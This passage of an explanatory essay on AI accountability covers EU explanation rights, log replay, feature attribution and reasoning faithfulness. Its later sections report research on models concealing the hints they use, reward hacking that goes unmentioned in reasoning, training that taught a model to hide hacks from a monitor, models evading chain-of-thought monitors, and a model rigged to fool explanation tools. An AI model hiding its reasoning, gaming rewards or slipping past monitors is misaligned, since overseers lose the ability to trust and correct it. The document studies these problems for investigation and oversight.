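Other regulators are still interested in such factors. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The borrower's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the data. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so a tenant with a wrong entry in their rental history knows whom to ask for a correction.

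### The right that stops at infrastructure

Article 86 of the AI Act is the EU's newest right to an explanation, and it covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides an equivalent right, so it matters only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

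The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers hardly any AI controllers. It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and expressly excludes point 2 of that list, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure in areas such as road traffic and heating supply. It also does not cover products that are high-risk under the Act's other route, including medical devices and lifts, because they are not in Annex III. One of the few safety-related uses it does cover is software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

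If a learned controller managing a city's heating network cuts the supply to one district during a cold spell to protect the rest, a resident who falls seriously ill has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Her neighbour would have a right to an explanation, under either the GDPR or the AI Act, if a bank used a scoring model in refusing the neighbour a €500 overdraft.

There are reasons for the exclusion. A heating controller regulates pressure and temperature and does not make decisions about named individuals. A single fault could produce 50,000 requests for explanations. A detailed account of how the system chooses which district to cut off could also help an attacker. But the Court of Justice has already shown how to handle secrets, by having the company explain itself in confidence to an authority that decides what to pass on. Legislators could have done the same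 for infrastructure instead of removing the right.

The starting date of Article 86 is also unclear. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but not the chapter containing Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules for Annex III uses start to apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

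### The duty in one company, the evidence in another

If the applicant is right, deployers' duty to explain decisions begins 16 months before Article 13 requires providers to give them the information they need to do so. That gap will close in December 2027, but a more general problem will remain. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis of EU law published in November 2026, describes how the organisation that must explain a decision is increasingly separate from the organisations that hold the evidence.

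Several companies may contribute to a loan refusal: the lender, its software provider, a cloud service, the developer of the underlying model and the suppliers of data. The lender's records often show only the AI service's inputs and outputs, and commonly omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds and any later processing of the result. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system the lender tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Without version records, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced the disputed result.

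| Rule | Who must explain | Who probably holds the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | The company that calculated the score, if others rely on it heavily | The same company |
| US credit law | The lender | The supplier of the model |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The provider, and whoever supplied its underlying model |

The SCHUFA ruling placed the duty to explain on the company that knew how the score was calculated. This works when one company calculates the score, but less well when an AI agent reads a bank statement with one company's model, looks up an address with another's tool and applies the bank's own threshold, because no participant knows the whole procedure.

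American credit law leaves the duty to explain a decision with the lender, whoever built the model. A lender cannot safely use a model if the supplier will not reveal which factors counted, so suppliers have a commercial reason to cooperate. This seems the more robust approach for long supply chains, since the applicant always knows whom to ask. But it depends on lenders fearing the consequences of failing to explain, and the withdrawal of the circulars has made those consequences less likely.

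The AI Act requires a company that supplies components or a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Some free and open-source components are exempt. The deployer has no similar right to the provider's evidence about a particular decision. It gets the instructions, the logs under its own control, and whatever else its contract allows.

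If the cooling controller ran on its provider's servers, the plant company would have a record of the sensor readings it sent and the valve settings it received. The provider would know that it had retrained the model three weeks before the accident, but a safety regulator would question the plant manager, who might not know about the change.

A deployer can deal with much of this in the purchase contract, which can require the provider to return a version number with every output, give notice before changing the model, and hand over its records after an incident. A large bank can insist on such terms, as the FCA's guidance on supplier notice encourages, but a small lender renting the same model may have to accept the provider's standard terms. The contract also has to settle how long the provider keeps old versions, because a version number is of little use once the provider has deleted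 that version.

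## Does a complete log explain why a model acted?

If the plant company's contract makes its provider hand over everything, investigators will have every reading the cooling controller received, every command it sent and a copy of the trained network. They may still be unable to tell the burned worker why the controller cut the flow.

### One second in the log

An entry for one second near the start of the accident might look like this:

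| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 |
| Model version | 3.2, with the fingerprint of the network file |
| Inputs | 200 readings, including vessel temperature 96.4 °C and pressure 3.1 bar |
| Flow before the decision | 52 litres a minute |
| Network's output | 38 litres a minute |
| Limits set by the integrator | 30 to 120 litres a minute |
| Command sent, and flow measured afterwards | 38; 38 |
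| Alarms | None |
| Human interventions | None |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file. If anyone changes a single number in the network, the code changes too.

The entry shows that the controller ordered the cut in cooling, so a stuck valve did not cause it. The integrator's limits did not affect this command, because 38 is well inside them. The entry also shows that no alarm sounded and nobody touched the controls. But it does not explain why the network reduced cooling after receiving a reading of 96 degrees.

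### Running the decision again

Replay means running the same model version on the recorded inputs to reproduce its decision. An engineer loads version 3.2, checks the fingerprint, feeds in the 200 readings and compares the result with the log. If the network again produces 38, the log and the network match. If it produces 61, somebody has altered the log, kept the wrong file or missed a fault in the computer at the plant.

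Replaying a decision from the log can fail for practical reasons. The provider may have retrained the network and deleted the old version. The log may hold hourly averages or rounded readings, when the network received exact values. Some controllers also carry information forward from earlier readings, so replaying their decisions requires every input since the last restart. An agent built on a language model may have read a web page that has since changed.

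A computer can also give different results from identical inputs, because it stores numbers with limited precision and the order in which it adds them can affect the last digits. In most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Graphics chips split a long sum into parts, and the split can depend on what else the chip is doing. This hardly matters for a valve setting, but a language model chooses each word based on the ones before, so one tiny difference can change the rest of the text.

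In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to a language model 1,000 times with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed each request together with a varying number of other people's requests. When they rewrote the calculations so that this number no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An investigator can therefore replay an agent exactly only if the operator was already using such calculations when the agent acted. Otherwise, the investigator can at best report how often reruns give the same result, such as "it sent the same command in 83 of 100 reruns".

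Replaying the whole eight minutes is harder than replaying one second. If the controller had chosen 60 litres at 02:14:07, the vessel would have been cooler at 02:14:08, and the recorded readings would no longer apply. The engineer needs a simulation of the plant to estimate the new readings, and the simulation's accuracy in hot batches may be as doubtful as the controller's.

Even a perfect replay only repeats the arithmetic that produced the output of 38 from the readings and the network's stored numbers. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could read the rule that the software followed, which nobody can do with this network.

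### Changing one reading at a time

Replay is still useful, because an engineer who can rerun a decision can also change it. In a *counterfactual test*, the engineer alters one input, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the output moves. Suppose the results are these:

| Change to the recorded readings | Flow chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Temperature lowered from 96.4 to 85 °C | 37 |
| Pressure lowered from 3.1 to 2.4 bar | 71 |

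This looks like progress. The network hardly responded to the temperature, and high pressure made it cut the cooling.

Tests that change one input at a time can also mislead. Suppose the vessel has two pressure gauges and the network responds to whichever reads higher. Lowering either reading alone leaves the flow at 38, so neither gauge appears to matter, but lowering both raises the flow to 71. Changing one input alone may also create a physically impossible state. In a closed vessel, for example, pressure usually falls with temperature. The network's output for an impossible state may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real ones.

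### Sharing out the credit

To deal with inputs that act together, engineers often use Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a team whose members contribute jointly. Applied to a model, the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's actual output and its output at some *baseline*, a reference set of inputs. The share of input i is:

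φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The last bracket is the change in output when input i joins the group, and the fraction in front makes the result an average over every order in which the inputs could join. For the two pressure gauges, the method attributes 16.5 litres of the 33-litre drop to each, which is better than concluding that neither mattered.

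With 200 inputs there are about 10⁶⁰ possible groups of inputs, so software estimates each input's contribution from a sample of them. The most popular tool of this kind is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

The formula leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst. Take a model with two inputs and a rule that anybody can read:

output = T × P

The log records T = 2, P = 3 and an output of 6. The baseline is (1, 1). The two inputs can be switched from baseline to their logged values in only two orders, so each input's share is the average of two changes. Switching T first raises the output from 1 to 2, a change of 1, and switching T after P raises it from 3 to 6, a change of 3, so T's share is 2. Switching P first adds 2 and switching it second adds 4, so its share is 3.

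| Baseline (T, P) | Output at the baseline | Share of T | Share of P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three rows describe the same model and the same log entry, and the arithmetic is correct in each. But T accounts for half of the output in the first row and none of it in the last, because each row compares the event with a different baseline. In the last row's baseline, T was already 2, so T cannot account for any of the difference.

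In a lawsuit over the plant, if T came from the plant company's thermometer and P from the integrator's pressure gauge, the plant company's expert would have good reason to prefer the last row. A court could ask each expert to justify the baseline before seeing the results. For an accident, a sensible baseline is the last comparable batch that went well, because people usually want to know what was different this time.

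### Explanations that fail

More basically, the last row also shows that an input with a share of zero can still affect the output. T has a share of zero, but raising it from 2 to 3 would raise the output from 6 to 9.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen with almost any reasonably flexible model, including ordinary neural networks. Their theorem covers methods whose shares add up to the difference between the output and its average at the baseline, and which give each effect its own share when a model simply adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, both meet these conditions.

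When a controller has only one input, that input's share is the output minus the average output over past batches. Suppose two controllers use only temperature, both choose 40 litres at 95 degrees, and both averaged 60 litres in the past. Temperature gets a share of −20 in each. At 96 degrees, one raises the flow to 44 and the other lowers it to 36. The explanations at 95 degrees are identical, but one controller is much more dangerous. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for whatever behaviour the user wants to distinguish, because a flexible model can behave one way near the case in question and keep the same average by changing its output elsewhere.

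They express the result as a limit on any test that uses only the shares:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how reliably it rules out one that is absent. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit. So in the worst case, using the shares to decide whether more pressure means more or less cooling may be no better than tossing a coin.

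Worst cases can be rare, and the theorem does not apply to simple models such as a weighted sum, where the shares are accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on real data, ten for each dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing at two practical tasks: finding the direction in which to change an input and spotting the inputs that affect the output locally. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case did better on tables of data, but none of the methods did well on images. The failure of SHAP and Integrated Gradients is serious for a credit applicant who wants to know whether to pay off a card or wait six months.

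In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported that common explanation methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A company can also rig a model to produce misleading explanations, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020. Tools such as SHAP work by feeding a model many altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built a model that decided real cases by race but recognised the altered inputs and treated them fairly, so the explanations attributed its decisions to harmless factors. A provider that expects a court to order disclosure could do the same, and an expert who had only the explanations would not notice.

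Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly which question needs an answer, then running the model many times on suitably varied inputs and examining the results. For example, to find out whether rising pressure makes the controller reduce the cooling in hot batches, an engineer can feed it 10,000 hot batches with different pressures and plot the flows. This requires the actual model, so a right to replay is more useful to an investigator than a chart of Shapley values.

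### Using a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by making important decisions with models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards with a few factors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. If the explanation is right nine times in ten, nobody knows which cases it gets wrong.

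Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. American courts have used COMPAS for this, a proprietary tool whose workings are secret, but three rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Rudin suspects that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, and that companies have a commercial reason to keep their models obscure.

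No one has a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians in camera images or holds a conversation, so simple models can't replace neural networks for every task. Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest for tabular data, such as the readings from a chemical plant. A cooling controller could be a table that gives the flow for each combination of temperature and pressure. If a neural network saved 6% of a $2 million annual energy bill and the table saved 5%, using the table would cost the plant $20,000 a year, but anyone could check it in advance. Many managers would accept that cost if they had to sign for the controller.

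Engineers sometimes get a controller that is both capable and readable by training a network first and then fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. Osbert Bastani and colleagues did this in 2018 with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They used the tree itself as the controller, so the explanation always matched what the controller did. They could then prove, for example, that it would never lose a simplified version of the video game Pong. The approach gets harder as tasks get bigger, because the tree can become too large for anyone to read.

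Readable rules also don't guarantee safety. The MCAS rule was easy to state, but Boeing and its regulator missed the flaw in it.

### Did it mean to?

People who ask why something happened often want to know whether it was deliberate. The controller has no intentions in the sense that matters for blame, but investigators can still ask whether it behaved as if it were steering towards the harm or away from it. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops a way to measure this from an agent's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

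The method needs a model of the surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. From that, a program calculates three probabilities for the harmful event: the lowest that any policy could achieve, the highest, and the one that the agent's actual policy produces. Two numbers follow:

agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose the best possible cooling policy would have given a 2% chance of opening the relief valve that night, the worst a 40% chance, and the controller's own policy a 36% chance. Agency is the gap between the best and worst policies, 38 percentage points, so the controller had substantial influence. The intention quotient is the gap between the controller's policy and the best one, 34 points, divided by 38. That is about 0.89, close to what a saboteur would score. If the lowest chance had been 35% and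 the highest 37%, the quotient would mean very little, because the choice of policy could have changed the chance by at most 2 points.

An accident sometimes leaves an agent little room to act, as when a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car. In such cases, Cano Córdoba's retrospective analysis generates similar scenarios, for instance with the pedestrian further away, and checks whether the agent uses the extra room to avoid the collision or to cause it.

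The quotient measures less than its name suggests. The controller scored 0.89 because the cheapest flow was also the most dangerous one, and a controller indifferent to danger would get the same score as a malicious one. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to test the controller in situations where a high flow is also the cheapest. The score also describes only the software. A high score would be a reason to question the people who rewarded the controller for saving energy, but it is not evidence that any of them wanted someone hurt.

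### When the model writes its own reasons

Suppose the plant replaces the controller with an agent built on a language model, which writes out its reasoning before each command. The log entry at 02:14:07 now includes "Pressure is high, so the batch is nearly complete; reducing flow to save energy." If that is a faithful explanation, it looks like what the worker asked for.

Researchers mostly test this with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a clue that points to a different answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The clue must have caused the switch in most of those cases, so a faithful account should mention it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues that the order of the options or a suggested wrong answer could sway models without any sign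 of it in what they wrote.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long working notes before they answer, mention the hints they use. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a message implying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

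In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a planted flaw earned points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Some instead wrote elaborate false arguments for the wrong answer.

The rates vary so much between experiments that no single figure describes a model's honesty about its reasons.

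| Test | Model | How often it mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of hint (Chen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Cues in general-knowledge questions (Chua and Evans) | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| The same cues | DeepSeek's model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Harmful hints in logic puzzles (Cornish and Rogers) | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% |
| Helpful hints in the same puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | Under 2% |

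In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) consider their result promising because reasoning models did far better than the older kind. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes results from 445 puzzles that are more worrying for an investigator. They suggest that a model may report a cue that would lead it astray but leave out one that helped it reach the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint tests set the wrong standard, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A written account is always shorter than the computation behind it, so an omission may make the account incomplete rather than unfaithful. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues used other methods to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with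 meaningless filler. If inserting a mistake changes the answer, the model was using the text.

An incomplete explanation can still be true, but it is less useful for accountability because the missing factor is often the one that matters. For example, a bank's model could write only true sentences about an applicant's debts and leave out the postcode that decided the outcome.

### Reasoning as a warning sign

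A model's written reasoning can help detect misbehavior even when it poorly explains why the model acted. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as making a program skip its own tests. A second model that read only the agent's actions caught about 60% of the hacks. One that also read the agent's reasoning caught about 95%, often because the agent had written down its plan. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reports that this kind of monitoring is one of its most effective techniques.

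Penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut backfires. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

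During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. For this reason, Google avoids training directly against its monitors and urges other companies to do the same.

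An investigator can draw a practical rule from these results. A passage in which the agent writes that it will skip a safety check is strong evidence. A clean record is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that some improper cue swayed an agent, and that the agent mentions such cues 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. After reading reasoning that contains no mention of it, the investigator should lower the estimate only a little:

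(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

Monitoring may also become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection for now, since the most consequential tasks tend to be hard.

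### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable, *interpretability* researchers can examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An engineer can record all of these numbers during a replay, but there are millions of them and none are labeled.

For some years, researchers hoped to find combinations of artificial neurons that each stood for one concept. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and attempts to use the maps as lie detectors generally did no better than simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Opposing experts in a court case could have exploited these weaknesses. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimated that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons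 had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such results can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.

Anthropic has had more success translating activations into sentences with a method called Natural Language Autoencoders, which The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains. One model describes a set of activations in English, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together until the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild them must contain most of their information.

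Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and had a secret it could use for blackmail. The model declined and gave ethical reasons. The translated activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which appeared nowhere in its written reasoning. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model was treating the situation as a test. The rate was 4% on ordinary conversations, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence on its own.

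These descriptions are also post-hoc explanations, since another model writes them, but they are better evidence when someone can check them another way. Anthropic's auditors used the tool to trace why Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and it led them to faulty training data, which anyone with access could then inspect. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with being tested, as Nanda and colleagues recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. That experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers altered one thing and the behaviour changed.

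Anthropic is cautious about what interpretability tools can prove. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to fully explain its models to safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. Full explanation had proved difficult, but translating a model's activity into text was proving practical enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are still in demand for investigations because the cause of an incident often depends on what the model was computing when it acted.

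A court should probably treat such evidence as a lead for further investigation. These methods need access to the network's internal numbers, so a plant company that rents its model over the internet has to rely on the provider's analysis of its own product.

### Which questions a log can answer

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the system do, and when? | Event log |
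| Which version was running? | Event log, if it includes a fingerprint |
| Who intervened, and what could they see? | Event log, if it includes approvals and screens |
| Would the system do it again? | Replay |
| Which inputs made a difference? | Many replays with altered inputs |
| What in the training produced this behaviour? | Training data, reward and test records, or retraining |
| Why did nobody prevent it? | Safety case, emails and interviews |

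Investigators can answer the first three questions almost completely from a good log, and those answers often determine who pays. The last question has little to do with the model, which is one reason the inquiries into the Tempe and 737 MAX crashes spent so much time on the companies.

The middle three questions are about the model's general behaviour, so nobody can answer them from a record of one night. At the chemical plant, investigators could probably still answer them. The counterfactual tests showed that high pressure made the controller cut the cooling. The training data might then show that in every past batch the pressure peaked late, when the reaction was almost over and little cooling was needed. In the hot batch, the pressure rose early. The engineers could test this explanation by adding simulated hot batches to the training data, retraining the network and checking whether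 the fault disappeared. For a small network, this would take perhaps a day.

Retraining the model would give the worker a real answer that an opposing expert could try to refute. Nobody outside a large AI company can do this for an agent built on a frontier language model, and retraining one costs far too much for a single accident. Investigators would have only the log, some reruns and the agent's own account.
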